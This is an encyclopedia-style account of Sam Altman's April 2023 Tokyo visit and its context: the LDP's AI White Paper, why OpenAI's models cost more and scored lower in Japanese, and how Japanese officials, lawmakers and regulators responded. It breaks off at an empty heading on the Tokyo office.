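# Sam Altman's April 2023 visit to Tokyo and the origins of OpenAI Japan

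## Japan's debate over ChatGPT before the visit

Japan was already debating what to do with ChatGPT, a chat program made by the American artificial intelligence company OpenAI, when Sam Altman visited Tokyo in April 2023. The ruling party had drafted a national AI strategy and wanted closer work with foreign developers. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida on 10 April and said that day that the company was looking at opening a Japanese office and improving its models' Japanese. A year later, OpenAI opened an office in Tokyo, its first in Asia.

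Altman, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and others founded OpenAI at the end of 2015 as a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, and it later added a for-profit subsidiary. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which anyone could use for free. The program runs on large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. A stronger model, GPT-4, followed in March 2023. By April, people around the world were searching Google for "ChatGPT" almost forty times as often as for AI, according to *第四次 AIブーム（ChatGPT）による世界の AIガバナンス制度の進化* (Ichikawa, 2023), a Hitotsubashi University working paper on ChatGPT and AI governance. In Japan, the new boom reversed a decline in searches for AI that had begun around 2017.

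### The ruling party's project team

The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which led the government, set up a Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs on 3 February 2023, chaired by the lawmaker Masaaki Taira. In the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024), the team called its first report the "big bang" of Japanese AI and said it had recognized the technology's importance in late autumn 2022. That date is a little generous, since the team did not exist until February, but the LDP still moved quickly in forming it two months after ChatGPT's launch.

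The team held seven hearings between 3 February and 23 March. Officials from the Cabinet Office and the Digital Agency came to the first, along with a lawyer. On 17 February the team heard Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo and one of the country's best-known AI researchers, and Kazuto Ataka of Keio University. Later guests included Joichi Ito of the Chiba Institute of Technology, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, Toru Nishikawa of the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks, and Ren Ito of Stability AI, which makes image generators. OpenAI is not on the list, but the Japanese subsidiary of its investor Microsoft briefed the team on 17 March about ChatGPT and the two companies behind it.

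A party project team has no power over ministries and no budget. It writes proposals, and the cabinet decides what to do with them. The Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, citing the Japanese daily Nikkan Kogyo Shimbun, reported that politicians were taking the initiative on AI policy from the ministries, which used to propose it for parliament to review. The ministries had also left room for politicians to lead. The government had published or updated an AI strategy every year from 2019 to 2022, but for 2023 it planned only a chapter in a broader innovation strategy.

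### What the AI White Paper recommended

The team's proposal, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (AI White Paper, 2023), is available in a full draft dated 30 March. A working group of four lawyers and a McKinsey consultant helped write it. It opens by describing Japan as a laggard, placed 29th of 63 countries in a Swiss ranking of digital competitiveness and last on some measures of how well a country uses its data. About 21% of Japanese companies had adopted AI, compared with 44% in the United States.

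The team recommended that Japan both use foreign large models and build its own. It said Japanese companies and researchers should first gain experience quickly by building on leading foreign models or partnering with their makers, while the state kept funding basic capability at home. The team put foreign models first because many of the experts it consulted agreed that Japan could not easily produce a competitive model in the short term from domestic resources alone.

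The slides for Matsuo's hearing, Matsuo Lab's *AIの進化と日本の戦略* (2023), show one source of that pessimism. Matsuo's group explained the scaling law, the finding that a model improves as its developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). The group listed 175 billion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, 280 billion for DeepMind's Gopher in 2021 and 540 billion for Google's PaLM in 2022, and called this competition a war of scale. On computing power, it therefore recommended that the government expand domestic facilities and let companies and research institutes share them.

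The LDP team argued that models that had learned too little about Japan would handle Japanese matters badly, which could hurt the country's economic competitiveness. Its example was a foreign image generator that could not produce a convincing picture of Japan. It wanted the government to supply suitable Japanese data to both foreign and domestic models, prepare public records for AI use, and lead the building of a Japanese text collection. The team was ready to help an American company improve its product because it believed Japanese users would benefit, even though reserving the data for domestic companies might have done more to limit dependence on foreign AI.

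Ministries were to start several pilot projects at once and show results quickly. The suggested tasks were clerical: drafting ministers' answers to parliamentary questions, helping with legal drafting, analysing statistics, writing minutes, checking application forms for gaps, and answering the public's questions about rules.

The last part concerned regulation and went further than Japan's usual position. Since 2019 the government had relied on nonbinding guidelines and left any binding rules to sector-specific laws, such as those for medicine and transport. Ichikawa connects this preference with culture, arguing that Europeans grew up with HAL and the Terminator, while Japanese people grew up with Astro Boy and Doraemon and so expect to get along with machines and want fewer controls on them. The project team gave a simpler reason, that officials did not want to obstruct innovation. Both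 explanations may be true.

The team thought the approach needed another look, whatever its origin. AI products would increasingly cross borders and the leading models came from Western companies, so the team expected the disadvantages of a Japanese framework wholly unlike the Western ones to outweigh the benefits at some point. It therefore asked the government to study measures, including legislation, against serious violations of human rights, threats to national security and interference in democratic processes, but it did not propose a law.

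The Liberal Democratic Party's recommendations on AI were almost entirely written before Altman's visit. *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), the party's final Japanese summary, came three days after the visit, on 13 April, but all thirty of its recommendations were already in the draft of 30 March, most of them word for word. The most interesting edit changed "language bias" and "Japanese-language data" to "data bias" and "Japan-related data", which would also cover pictures and cultural material. The party's English summary, *The AI White Paper* (2023), still has "Japanese language data".

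So the idea of feeding Japanese data to foreign models did not come from the meetings of 10 April. Microsoft's briefing in March makes earlier influence harder to rule out. It is also unclear who outside the party had read the draft by then. One copy is stamped "strictly confidential", but a working group member's law firm lists the same draft as a publication of 30 March in an entry for Sanbe (2023), *AI White Paper*.

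### Why the models were weaker in Japanese

The complaint about language had two technical grounds. The first was training data, the text from which a model learns. *How well does ChatGPT speak Japanese?* (Passaglia, 2023), a technical essay written that spring, reported that GPT-3's training data was about 92% English and 0.2% Japanese. OpenAI gave no breakdown by language for GPT-4, but it wrote that "the majority of pretraining data and our alignment data is in English" (quoted in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, 2024). Alignment data consists of the examples and ratings a company uses to adjust a model's behaviour after the main training.

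The second part is the token, the piece of text that a model reads or writes in one step. OpenAI's software builds its list of tokens by a method called byte pair encoding. It starts from bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, and most Japanese characters take three. The software finds the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a large reference collection of text and makes that pair a token. It repeats this, counting each new token as a unit, until the list holds roughly 100,000 entries. Sequences that are common in the collection end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay split into several.

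If the collection is mostly English, as Passaglia inferred OpenAI's was, English words get single tokens. In GPT-4, "dog" took one token, while the Japanese word for dog, the single character 犬, took three. The ratio is smaller over a longer text but still large. The Lord's Prayer took 68 tokens in English and 142 in Japanese.

OpenAI charged developers by the token, so the same request cost more in Japanese, which uses more tokens than English. *Evaluating GPT-4 and ChatGPT on Japanese Medical Licensing Examinations* (Kasai, Kasai and colleagues, 2023) reported one exam prompt that used 779 tokens in Japanese and 447 in English. At GPT-4's launch price of three cents per thousand input tokens, that prompt would cost about 2.3 cents in Japanese and 1.3 cents in English. The standard model could also take in only 8,192 tokens at a time. Kasai and colleagues found that Japanese took about twice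 as many tokens overall, and at that ratio the limit allowed roughly half as much text in Japanese as in English.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the accuracy of GPT-4's answers in different languages. The company used software to translate MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, from English into other languages. GPT-4 answered 85.5% of the questions correctly in English and 79.9% in Japanese (the report shows these results as a chart, and Passaglia gives the numbers). GPT-3.5, the older model behind the free version of ChatGPT, scored only about 70% in English, so GPT-4 already did much better in Japanese than the model most English speakers were using did in English.

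These results date from March 2023, and the test had weaknesses even then. Machine translation can garble a question, and many of the questions reflect American schooling. Kasai and colleagues avoided both problems by using Japan's own medical licensing exams, which were already in Japanese. GPT-4 passed all six exams from 2018 to 2023, although choosing the answers that most students chose would have scored much higher. The older ChatGPT model usually did better when it first translated the questions into English, which suggests that some of its difficulty was with Japanese rather than medicine. It also made mistakes specific to Japan. On one exam question, it chose to help a dying patient end his life, which is illegal in Japan and counts heavily against a candidate.

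Token counts explain the extra cost and the slower replies much better than they explain the lower scores. Passaglia counted about six times as many tokens in Greek as in English for the same prayer, yet GPT-4 scored 81.4% in Greek, slightly better than in Japanese. The LDP's remedy of more Japanese training data might well make a model more accurate, but only OpenAI could change the token list, and the White Paper draft does not mention tokens.

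Passaglia saw the cost problem as a reason for Japan to develop its own models in the long run rather than depend on "the benevolence of foreign companies". The essay still ranks GPT-4 as the best model for Japanese at the time, ahead of HyperCLOVA, from the Japanese messaging company LINE. The LDP team had tried in writing to resolve this conflict between avoiding dependence on foreign companies and using the best available model.

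The accuracy gap later narrowed a great deal. In *JMMMU* (2024), a test that combines questions with images, the English and Japanese scores of OpenAI's newer GPT-4o differed by only 0.3 percentage points on questions that did not depend on culture. The gap in token counts has generally been more persistent. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that every non-English language in its sample still needed more tokens than English with each of the three tokenizers tested.

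### The last two weeks before the visit

On 29 March, the day before the date on the White Paper draft, Kazuma Nakatani of the opposition Constitutional Democratic Party questioned Prime Minister Kishida in a lower house committee using questions from ChatGPT. Nakatani said he had asked the program what it would ask the prime minister if it were a member of the house. One question, TIME reported, was whether Kishida had listened enough to local governments and health workers before revising Covid-19 policy. Kishida replied from a text that officials had helped to prepare, as Japanese ministers normally do, since members submit their questions in advance.

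Nakatani had also asked ChatGPT for a reply. He read it out and called it "more sincere and focused than the prime minister's answer", according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT raises host of issues over extent of usage*. Kishida good-humouredly insisted that his own was better, according to the South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT competes with Japanese prime minister for best responses*. The stunt exposed a real weakness of these exchanges, in which officials write most of the words. The LDP team had listed drafting such answers first among its examples of government pilots. The timing was probably a coincidence, as the team had finished its hearings a week earlier.

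That week, more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, signed an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. At about the same time, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data while it investigated a suspected breach of European privacy rules, in effect temporarily banning ChatGPT in the country. The ban was more awkward for Japanese officials than the letter, which was only an appeal. It came from a regulator in another G7 country and applied to a product that Japan's ruling party wanted ministries to try out.

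The sharpest worries in Japan were about education. Several universities had forbidden students to use ChatGPT for essays and reports, according to the New York Observer's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Visits Japan As Its Government Embraces ChatGPT*. In the week before Altman's arrival, Chief Cabinet Secretary Hirokazu Matsuno, the government's top spokesperson, said that the education ministry would draft guidelines for schools, amid fears that heavy use would harm pupils' learning. The LDP team had asked for such guidelines in its draft, noting that a pupil could now finish a composition in an instant and might lose the will to learn. But the team also wanted schools to teach AI literacy as part of the curriculum.

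Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023, and Kishida was to host the other leaders in Hiroshima in May. The LDP team had urged the government to use the summit to take an active part in writing international rules for AI. In early April, the government had about six weeks left to settle on a position.

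## The meetings of 10 April 2023 and what Altman proposed

Altman came to Tokyo on his first foreign trip since the launch of ChatGPT. On Monday 10 April he met Kishida, spoke to reporters at the prime minister's office and then joined a group of LDP legislators. The Kishida meeting was probably over by two in the afternoon. Reuters reported that it took place shortly after Matsuno had spoken to the press about government use of AI. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer published the Reuters story as *Japan eyes government AI adoption as OpenAI CEO mulls opening office* (2023), with a listed time of 12:57 p.m., which would be 1:57 p.m. in Tokyo if the paper was using Manila time.

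### The conversation with Kishida

Altman and Matsuno both described the conversation afterwards, Matsuno more specifically. He said Kishida and Altman had discussed AI's technological progress and merits, as well as risks including privacy and copyright infringement, according to a later Reuters story in Arab News, *OpenAI CEO considers opening office as Japan govt eyes adoption* (2023).

Altman told reporters that he and Kishida had discussed the technology's potential and how to mitigate its downsides, the Taipei Times (2023) reported. They had also talked about being thoughtful about the risks and making AI "as good for people as we can make it". The Japanese news agency Kyodo, as relayed by the Indian site LatestLY, reported that Altman said he had explained ChatGPT's advantages and disadvantages to the prime minister.

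These accounts are compatible, but in these reports only Matsuno names particular risks. *「AI技術はより進化する」 アルトマンCEO、学生と対話* (2023), a Jiji Press story about Altman's return to Tokyo that June, also mentioned copyright as a subject of the April meeting, but it gave no source and may have been repeating Matsuno. Privacy was an awkward subject for Altman that week because OpenAI had just presented the Italian regulator with measures to address the concerns behind its ban. A general remark about downsides kept Italy out of his comments on Japan. Matsuno had more reason to be specific because the government was considering ChatGPT for its own offices.

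The accounts also contain almost nothing about what Kishida said. Matsuno's phrase "exchanged views" implies that the prime minister contributed something, while in Kyodo's account Altman does the explaining. Neither includes any question or request from Kishida.

*The Prime Minister in Action in April 2023* (2023), the official English record from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, has no entry for Altman. Its two entries for 10 April are a meeting with the new governor of the Bank of Japan and a liaison meeting between the government and the ruling parties. The list does include minor events, such as gifts of rice and beef from farmers on 7 April.

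The omission casts no doubt on the meeting, because Matsuno confirmed it and photographers took pictures of Altman at the prime minister's office afterwards. It may only reflect how officials chose the entries, since the April list includes no visits by technology executives. The office did publish entries for some later meetings. When Kishida met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in San Francisco that November, it published *Courtesy call on Prime Minister KISHIDA by Google CEO (Summary)* (2023), which gives a starting time, a length of about 15 minutes and numbered points on what each man said. Altman got a very short entry, *Meeting with Mr. SON Masayoshi and Mr. Sam Altman* (2025), when he and SoftBank's chairman, Masayoshi Son, met Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba.

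### How firm the office plan was

Altman spoke cautiously about opening an office in Japan. He said OpenAI was "looking at opening an office", according to an early version of the Reuters story, which the Pakistani broadcaster Aaj News published as *Japan eyes AI adoption as OpenAI CEO visits PM Kishida* (2023). The Taipei Times also used "looking at". In the later Reuters version, Komiya and Sugiyama (2023) wrote that he was "considering" an office and an expansion of services in Japan. According to the Spanish-language site Portal Político, he had mentioned the possibility to Kishida in person as well as to reporters.

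Other outlets made the plan sound more settled. Kyodo reported that the company was planning to open an office. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, relaying Kyodo in *ChatGPT Founder Considers Expansion into Japan*, used "considers" in the headline but "plans" in the first sentence. The New York Observer went furthest, writing in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Visits Japan As Its Government Embraces ChatGPT* that Altman had "announced plans to open a new office".

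Reuters quoted the phrase "looking at", which describes a company that has not yet decided, though Kyodo's reporters may have heard a firmer remark elsewhere that day. Reuters, the Taipei Times and Portal Político give no city, opening date, staff numbers or budget for the office.

They do not say what the office would be for, either. Altman said he hoped to "engage with the wonderful talent" in Japan, which could mean hiring engineers, working with Japanese companies or both. The difference mattered to the LDP because a sales office would help Japanese companies buy OpenAI's products, while a research office might also train Japanese engineers to build large models, the skill the party's experts thought the country lacked.

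OpenAI's next steps also suggest that it had not yet decided whether to open an office in Japan. It opened offices in London and Dublin in 2023, and Tokyo became its third location abroad in April 2024, according to The Japan Times (2024). The newspaper still described the April 2023 statement as "looking at opening a Japan office".

### What better Japanese could have meant

The second plan was to improve OpenAI's models for Japan. Reuters quoted Altman telling reporters that the company hoped to "make the models better for Japanese language and Japanese culture". The Taipei Times paraphrased him more strongly, saying OpenAI would work to make its models as good as possible for both.

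The Taipei Times and Reuters seem to quote different parts of the same remark. The Taipei Times quotes Altman as hoping to spend more time in Japan, engage with its talent and build something great for the Japanese people. Reuters leaves out the opening items but includes making the models better for the Japanese language and culture. If this was one sentence, "We hope to" also applied to the better models. He gave no method, date or measure of success.

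The method matters because Japanese users had several problems with the models, and no single change would have fixed them all. To make answers more accurate, OpenAI could have trained its next model on more Japanese text. It could also have adjusted the existing model with Japanese examples and ratings, which is quicker but adds less new knowledge.

Neither step would have reduced the extra cost of using the models in Japanese. OpenAI could reduce that cost by lowering the price or by giving Japanese characters and words more entries in the token list. An existing model would need further training to use a new list, because a model learns a separate set of numbers for every token.

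Culture is harder to define than language. A model can write faultless Japanese and still be wrong about Japan, as GPT-4 was about Japanese law on helping a patient to die. More Japanese text might teach a model that law, but someone still has to decide which text to collect and which answers count as correct. Altman did not say whether OpenAI would do this itself or look for Japanese partners.

In OpenAI's own tests in March, GPT-4 had scored 5.6 percentage points lower in Japanese than in English. Altman could have promised to close that gap by a certain date. The scores would have been a poor measure of how well the model handled Japanese culture, but outsiders could have checked whether OpenAI kept the promise.

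Reuters and the Taipei Times also mention expanded services, which would not require better models. OpenAI could, for example, translate its menus, hire Japanese-speaking support staff or sign up more business customers. The Japan Times, looking back a year later, added that OpenAI planned to work with the government on mitigating risks and implementing regulations. Its wording leaves unclear whether Altman had said so in April 2023.

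The language plan was close to what the LDP wanted, though the party had made its request for more Japanese training data to the Japanese government. In the remarks reported by Reuters and the Taipei Times, Altman described the intended result but did not mention data, so it is unclear from them whether OpenAI would accept data from the government or on what terms. When OpenAI announced its Tokyo office a year later, it offered local businesses early access to a version of GPT-4 customised for Japanese.

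### The session with LDP legislators

After seeing Kishida, Altman attended a session with the LDP. Reuters places it at party headquarters, and Portal Político describes the audience as a group of the party's legislators. Neither report names anyone who attended or establishes that Taira's AI project team was the host, though it would have been the obvious choice.

The party was likely to give him a friendly hearing. The White Paper draft began with OpenAI and the shock ChatGPT had caused around the world. It quoted an expert who compared what was happening to the invention of the internal combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet.

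Altman told the legislators that Japan could play a significant part by adopting and using ChatGPT, according to Portal Político. He called Japan one of the world's centres of ChatGPT use, with more than a million daily active users. Earlier, he had told reporters, "It really is amazing to see the adoption of this technology in Japan."

A million people would be about 0.8% of Japan's population. That is a lot for a program that had been available for little more than four months, especially as the figure counts daily users rather than everyone who had signed up. But the number came from Altman, and only OpenAI could count its users directly. Portal Político does not report how the company defined an active user or how it determined who was in Japan. Altman was also speaking to Japanese lawmakers, and had every reason to choose a comparison that flattered their country. His claim that Japan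 was a world centre is hard to judge because Portal Político gives no numbers for other countries.

Altman's other theme was regulation. He said the Japanese authorities could help set the global agenda for regulating AI, to maximise its advantages and minimise its disadvantages. Reuters reported that he hoped Japan, as a geopolitical power, would play a role in both adopting AI and making rules for it. According to Portal Político, the G7 also came up in his meetings with politicians. Japan was to host the group's digital ministers at the end of April and its leaders in May.

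This closely matched the LDP's ambition to use the summit to help write international rules. It also suited OpenAI, because Italy had just blocked ChatGPT, while the Japanese government preferred nonbinding guidelines and was considering using ChatGPT itself. A larger role for Japan would probably have meant lighter international rules than a larger role for Italy. Altman may well have believed that Japan would regulate sensibly, but he was also encouraging a government whose approach benefited his company. In the reported remarks, he did not say which rules he wanted or whether they should be binding.

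Reuters and Portal Político mostly describe what Japan could do, namely use ChatGPT widely and help write the rules for it. Neither mentions a specific offer from OpenAI to the legislators, but both reports are short, so Altman may have made offers that they left out.

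## How Japanese officials, lawmakers and media responded

Shortly before Altman met Kishida on 10 April, Matsuno told reporters that the government would consider using tools such as ChatGPT to lighten officials' workload if it could resolve concerns about privacy and cybersecurity. According to Kyodo's account, relayed in ANI's *ChatGPT developer willing to open office in Japan amid concern over use* (2023), he was specifically worried about secret information and leaks of private data. When a reporter asked about Italy's ban, Matsuno replied only that Japan was aware of other countries' actions, according to the early Reuters story in the Inquirer.

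In these reports, Matsuno did not say who would decide that the concerns were settled, or how. On 14 April he said the government had no plans to regulate for now (「現状規制する考えない」, in a headline from the broadcaster TBS). Ichikawa lists this among a series of remarks by ministers that April, most of them about using AI in government.

Kishida's account of the meeting, reported by the public broadcaster NHK and quoted by Ichikawa, matched Matsuno's but added one subject, 「国際的なルールづくりについての考え方」 (how to think about international rule-making). On 25 April, Kishida said Japan supported the industrial use of generative AI and that the Hiroshima summit would address "international rules" for it, according to Awasthi (2023), a summary of a Reuters report.

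On 7 April, three days before the visit, Taro Kono, the digital minister, said AI could "greatly contribute" to changing how officials work, but that it would be difficult to bring ChatGPT into public offices soon because it produces falsehoods, Komiya and Sugiyama reported. A week later he said he wanted to hold a hackathon where officials would try out such tools.

In May Kono said he had asked ChatGPT who Kono Taro was and it had identified him as the prime minister, according to the South China Morning Post's *He's the guy pushing Japan to embrace AI*, a Bloomberg story. He had lost a run-off to Kishida two years earlier. "So you need to be careful," he said. But he argued that Japan's shrinking population made it more eager to try AI, and said the government was discussing the creation of data sets with Microsoft and other providers. This was close to the LDP's idea of supplying Japanese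 data to foreign developers, though his reported remarks did not mention OpenAI.

According to an NHK headline on 11 April, the industry minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, would consider using AI for parliamentary answers and other work if the concerns were resolved (「懸念解消なら国会答弁など活用検討」), the same condition Matsuno had set. The English record of Nishimura's 14 April press conference, METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), covers a subsidy of about 4.2 billion yen for quantum computing, electric cars and nuclear power, but not OpenAI or ChatGPT.

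A week later, a reporter asked Nishimura about generative AI in industry. He called ChatGPT "a hot topic", listed privacy, copyright and leaks as concerns, and said he preferred flexible rules to "uniformly imposing prior controls", according to METI's excerpt for 21 April. He did not mention OpenAI or its possible Japanese office. Both records are excerpts, so he may have said more, but the investment does not seem to have been a priority for him, as he talked mainly about Japan's own computing infrastructure.

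### Lawmakers and the idea of a Japanese ChatGPT

The LDP's policy council approved the AI White Paper on 13 April. Taira announced that it and a companion paper on web3 (internet services built on blockchains) were now party policy. On 9 May his two project teams delivered both papers to Kishida, according to a party notice on nishio, a website of machine-translated notes.

The project team also played a larger part in the visit than the first news reports showed. It had invited Altman to its meeting on 10 April, where he presented seven proposals for Japan, according to Ichikawa. TV Tokyo reported that Deputy Chief Cabinet Secretary Seiji Kihara and LDP lawmaker Akihisa Shiozaki, the project team's executive director, had handled coordination with the government.

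That summer, Shiozaki spoke at a Tokyo conference about whether Japan should build its own ChatGPT. The technology site CNET Japan summed up the policy he described as "We won't build the Battleship Yamato anymore" (translation from nishio). The Yamato, an enormous Japanese warship that American aircraft sank in 1945, has become a byword for expensive projects that are obsolete by the time they are finished. Shiozaki's point was presumably that the state should not spend heavily on one giant model, which fits the White Paper's advice to start with foreign models.

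Others argued that Japan should have a generative AI of its own. The online outlet Abema Times reported on 13 April that a vice-president of the University of Tokyo had taken this position, and a member of the government's new expert council did so in May. The council's minutes, AI Strategy Council (2023), do not name the member, who accepted that Japanese companies could build good services on foreign models in the short term but wanted a high-quality Japanese model in the long term. The member proposed building one at least as large as GPT-3, partly so that Japan would not have to write safety rules for a black box it could only observe from outside.

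Another member argued that the more Japan used AI controlled by foreign companies, the larger its trade deficit would grow. Japan already had a deficit of 4.7 trillion yen in information-related trade, and the member cited a forecast of nearly 10 trillion yen for cloud services alone by 2030.

According to the minutes, one council member also made an argument that supports Shiozaki's side. If the state planned a project now, won a budget and began development, the member said, the field would probably look completely different a year or two later. This is a good objection to a single government model, but a much weaker one to buying computers that many developers can share. The council's members broadly agreed on the need for more computing power.

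### How the press presented the visit

Kyodo reported the visit in the context of public worry about AI. ANI's version of the report opens with OpenAI's plans for a Japanese office "amid the growing concerns" about the unauthorised collection of personal data and the effect on learning. It then covers restrictions in other countries, the education ministry's work on school guidelines, and the G7 ministers' upcoming discussion of AI's dangers.

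The Asahi newspaper's headline that day was 「ChatGPT、日本に研究開発拠点の設置検討　CEOが首相と面会」 ("ChatGPT: research and development base in Japan under consideration; CEO meets prime minister"). A research and development base was closer to what the LDP wanted than the "office" in the Reuters report. ITmedia, a technology site, led with Altman's figure of more than a million Japanese users. Todaii's *The CEO of "ChatGPT" came to Japan for the first time* (2023), a news item in simple Japanese, reported Altman's view that the technology could improve people's lives in ways they had not imagined.

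The financial newspaper Nikkei reported in a 14 April headline that the government was setting up a team to study the use of ChatGPT. It had also closely followed Italy's demands on OpenAI. On 22 April the Yomiuri weighed the hope of more efficient ministries against doubts about accuracy and confidential information, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Government Establishes 'AI Strategy Team' to Respond to ChatGPT Spread*. In May, a Yomiuri headline on the expert council called copyright an important issue (「著作権は重要な論点」).

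This comparison relies on headlines for Asahi, Nikkei and the Yomiuri's May story. Editors choose headlines to attract readers, and a headline can leave out much of an article. Asahi's mention of a research base in its headline therefore doesn't show that its coverage was uncritical. The Japan Times's framing varied with the occasion. In June 2023 it reported on OpenAI's insufficient care with personal information, and a year later, when the Tokyo office opened, it noted that Altman had first raised the idea of an office during his visit.

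Dependence on a foreign company was less prominent in the day's coverage than in the debate about a Japanese model. The Mainichi newspaper's headline on the council's first meeting mentioned calls for stronger domestic development.

### Rules for the ministries

The government's AI Strategy Team, made up of officials from several ministries, first met on 24 April under Hideki Murai, an aide to the prime minister. The privacy regulator and the national cybersecurity centre also took part in the 25-minute meeting. Members agreed to ban chatbots from handling confidential information, according to a Jiji Press story in Arab News, *Japan govt starts discussing use of generative AI* (2023). The official minutes, *第1回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023), are less blunt, recording that members confirmed an approach based on the existing security rules and left another interministerial body to adopt it formally.

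By late May, the ministries had agreed that officials could experiment with the chatbot as long as they kept secrets out of it. They asked independent public agencies to follow the same rule and informed local governments. The agriculture ministry had already begun the central government's first test, using ChatGPT to simplify online manuals for subsidy applications, according to The Decoder (2023), which cited Bloomberg. The ministry gave the program only public information, which addressed Matsuno's worry about leaks but not Kono's about false answers, since a mistake in a manual could still mislead an applicant.

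On 26 June the Digital Agency held a training day on building ChatGPT into official work. Participants came up with ideas in the morning and then tried them through OpenAI's developer interface. In the slides, *ChatGPTを業務に組み込むためのハンズオン*, Osugi (2023) warned them not to trust an idea before testing it, and quoted a former Microsoft vice-president's estimate that only a third of the ideas tested at the company improved what they were supposed to improve.

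### The expert council and the Hiroshima AI Process

The AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts, met for the first time on 11 May with Kishida present. Yutaka Matsuo chaired the council and Hiroaki Kitano was a member. Both had briefed the LDP's project team earlier in the year. Kishida said countries were looking for a balance and none was choosing all promotion or all regulation (「推進一辺倒、規制一辺倒」). He told officials to work quickly so the results could go into the government's main economic policy document in June, Jiji Press reported.

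The council's 26 May paper, *AIに関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), listed seven risks: leaks and misuse of personal data, crime, disinformation, cyberattacks, harm to schooling, copyright infringement and unemployment. For most, the council wanted the government to apply existing law first and consider new measures where that fell short. It also counted failing to use AI as a risk, because Japan's productivity could fall behind.

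The paper also recommended giving Japanese companies and universities access to public data for AI development. The LDP had wanted to supply the data to foreign developers as well. The council did not rule that out, but its emphasis had moved towards domestic models.

Japan was already preparing for the G7, whose digital ministers met in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April and agreed to set up a forum on generative AI. Their declaration accepted that members could govern AI in different ways, which suited Japan. At the Hiroshima summit in May, G7 leaders turned the planned forum into the Hiroshima AI Process, under which ministers were to discuss generative AI and report back within the year.

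### The privacy regulator's warning to OpenAI

On 1 June the Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's privacy regulator, issued a warning to OpenAI. Most of it concerned sensitive personal information, which under Japanese law includes medical history and criminal records. Companies generally need a person's consent before acquiring such information, but a company that gathers huge amounts of text from the internet can easily collect it without consent.

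The commission's notice, *生成AIサービスの利用に関する注意喚起等について* (2023), required OpenAI to try to keep sensitive information out of the text it collected for training, and to reduce whatever got through as soon as possible after collection. If OpenAI still found sensitive information, it had to delete it or make the person unidentifiable before turning the text into a training set. It also had to stop collecting sensitive information from particular sites when the people concerned or the commission asked, unless it had a good reason to refuse.

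OpenAI also had to avoid handling sensitive information typed in by users who had opted out of having their data used for training, unless it had a legitimate reason. It had to explain in Japanese, to both users and non-users, what it used personal information for.

The warning, which came despite Altman's friendly reception in April, was fairly mild. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the commission had not confirmed any specific violation of the law, though it reserved the right to act again. Italy, by contrast, had stopped the service before negotiating, and Canada and Spain had opened investigations, according to the Cabinet Office's *ChatGPT等に対する各国の個人情報保護当局の対応*. *The first administrative guidance to generative AI platform* (2023), a law firm's newsletter from the Policy Research Institute, described the warning as the first to a company of this kind.

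The commission also warned ministries and businesses to make sure, before entering personal data into a chatbot, that the provider would not use the data to train a model. The commission said it was balancing individual rights against the public benefits of new technology.

### Whether the visit changed policy

The order of events makes the visit look influential. Altman came on 10 April, Nishimura talked about using AI for parliamentary answers the next day, and by 14 April the press was reporting plans for a government team. In his account of the meeting, Kishida also mentioned international rules, a subject he raised in Hiroshima a few weeks later.

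Most of this activity was under way before Altman arrived. On 4 April Matsuno said that the Cabinet Office would coordinate a response to ChatGPT if one was needed. On 7 April Kono said he wanted the G7 digital ministers to discuss ChatGPT and issue a "united message". Matsuno also set his condition for government use before Kishida and Altman met. Japan had been interested in international AI rules since at least 2016, when it presented draft principles to a G7 ministers' meeting.

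In December 2023, the LDP wrote in *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* that its White Paper and other work had prompted the government to speed up its AI policy, leading to the AI Strategy Team, the AI Strategy Council and Kishida's proposal for the Hiroshima AI Process. It did not mention Altman. The party had an interest in claiming credit, but Ichikawa also wrote in May 2023 that the government was organising itself in response to the LDP's work. The party had called for a clear command centre for AI policy in the White Paper, and the new council's chair was one of the experts it had consulted.

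Ichikawa's account suggests that the influence was partly in the other direction. Japan's light rules and G7 presidency gave American technology companies good reason to send their executives. Senior people from Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business also met LDP politicians that spring, and the Japanese press called the visits 「日本詣で」, a pilgrimage to Japan.

Altman's visit probably added some urgency. It made ChatGPT a topic in the prime minister's office and on the evening news, and the government would have found it awkward to have no plan for AI just after receiving OpenAI's chief executive. That could explain why the government formed the AI Strategy Team within two weeks. It is much harder to find a policy that Japan would not have adopted without the visit.

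## What became of the plans, 2023 to 2026

Altman returned to Tokyo in June, two months after meeting Kishida, but OpenAI took another ten months to open its office there. He had already planned the June visit when he met the prime minister, and the April trip was an addition. On 30 March, he announced on Twitter a tour of 17 cities, including Tokyo, for May and June, The Asia Business Daily reported.

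On 12 June 2023, Altman answered questions from students at Keio University in Tokyo. About 700 people attended the 40-minute session, according to Keio University's *Open Dialogue Session Held Between OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Keio Students* (2023). He said the same day that his tour had left him "quite optimistic" about global coordination on AI, Nussey reported for Reuters in *OpenAI CEO says 'optimistic' on global AI coordination* (2023). He had begun the tour sceptical that governments could cooperate in the short term.

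OpenAI also kept in touch with the LDP. The party's 2024 White Paper lists the project team's sessions, starting with Altman's in April 2023. OpenAI returned on 8 February 2024 and shared a session with Amazon's cloud business on new products and development plans. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Nvidia's chief executive had all briefed the team between those two sessions, so OpenAI was hardly getting special treatment.

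### The Tokyo office

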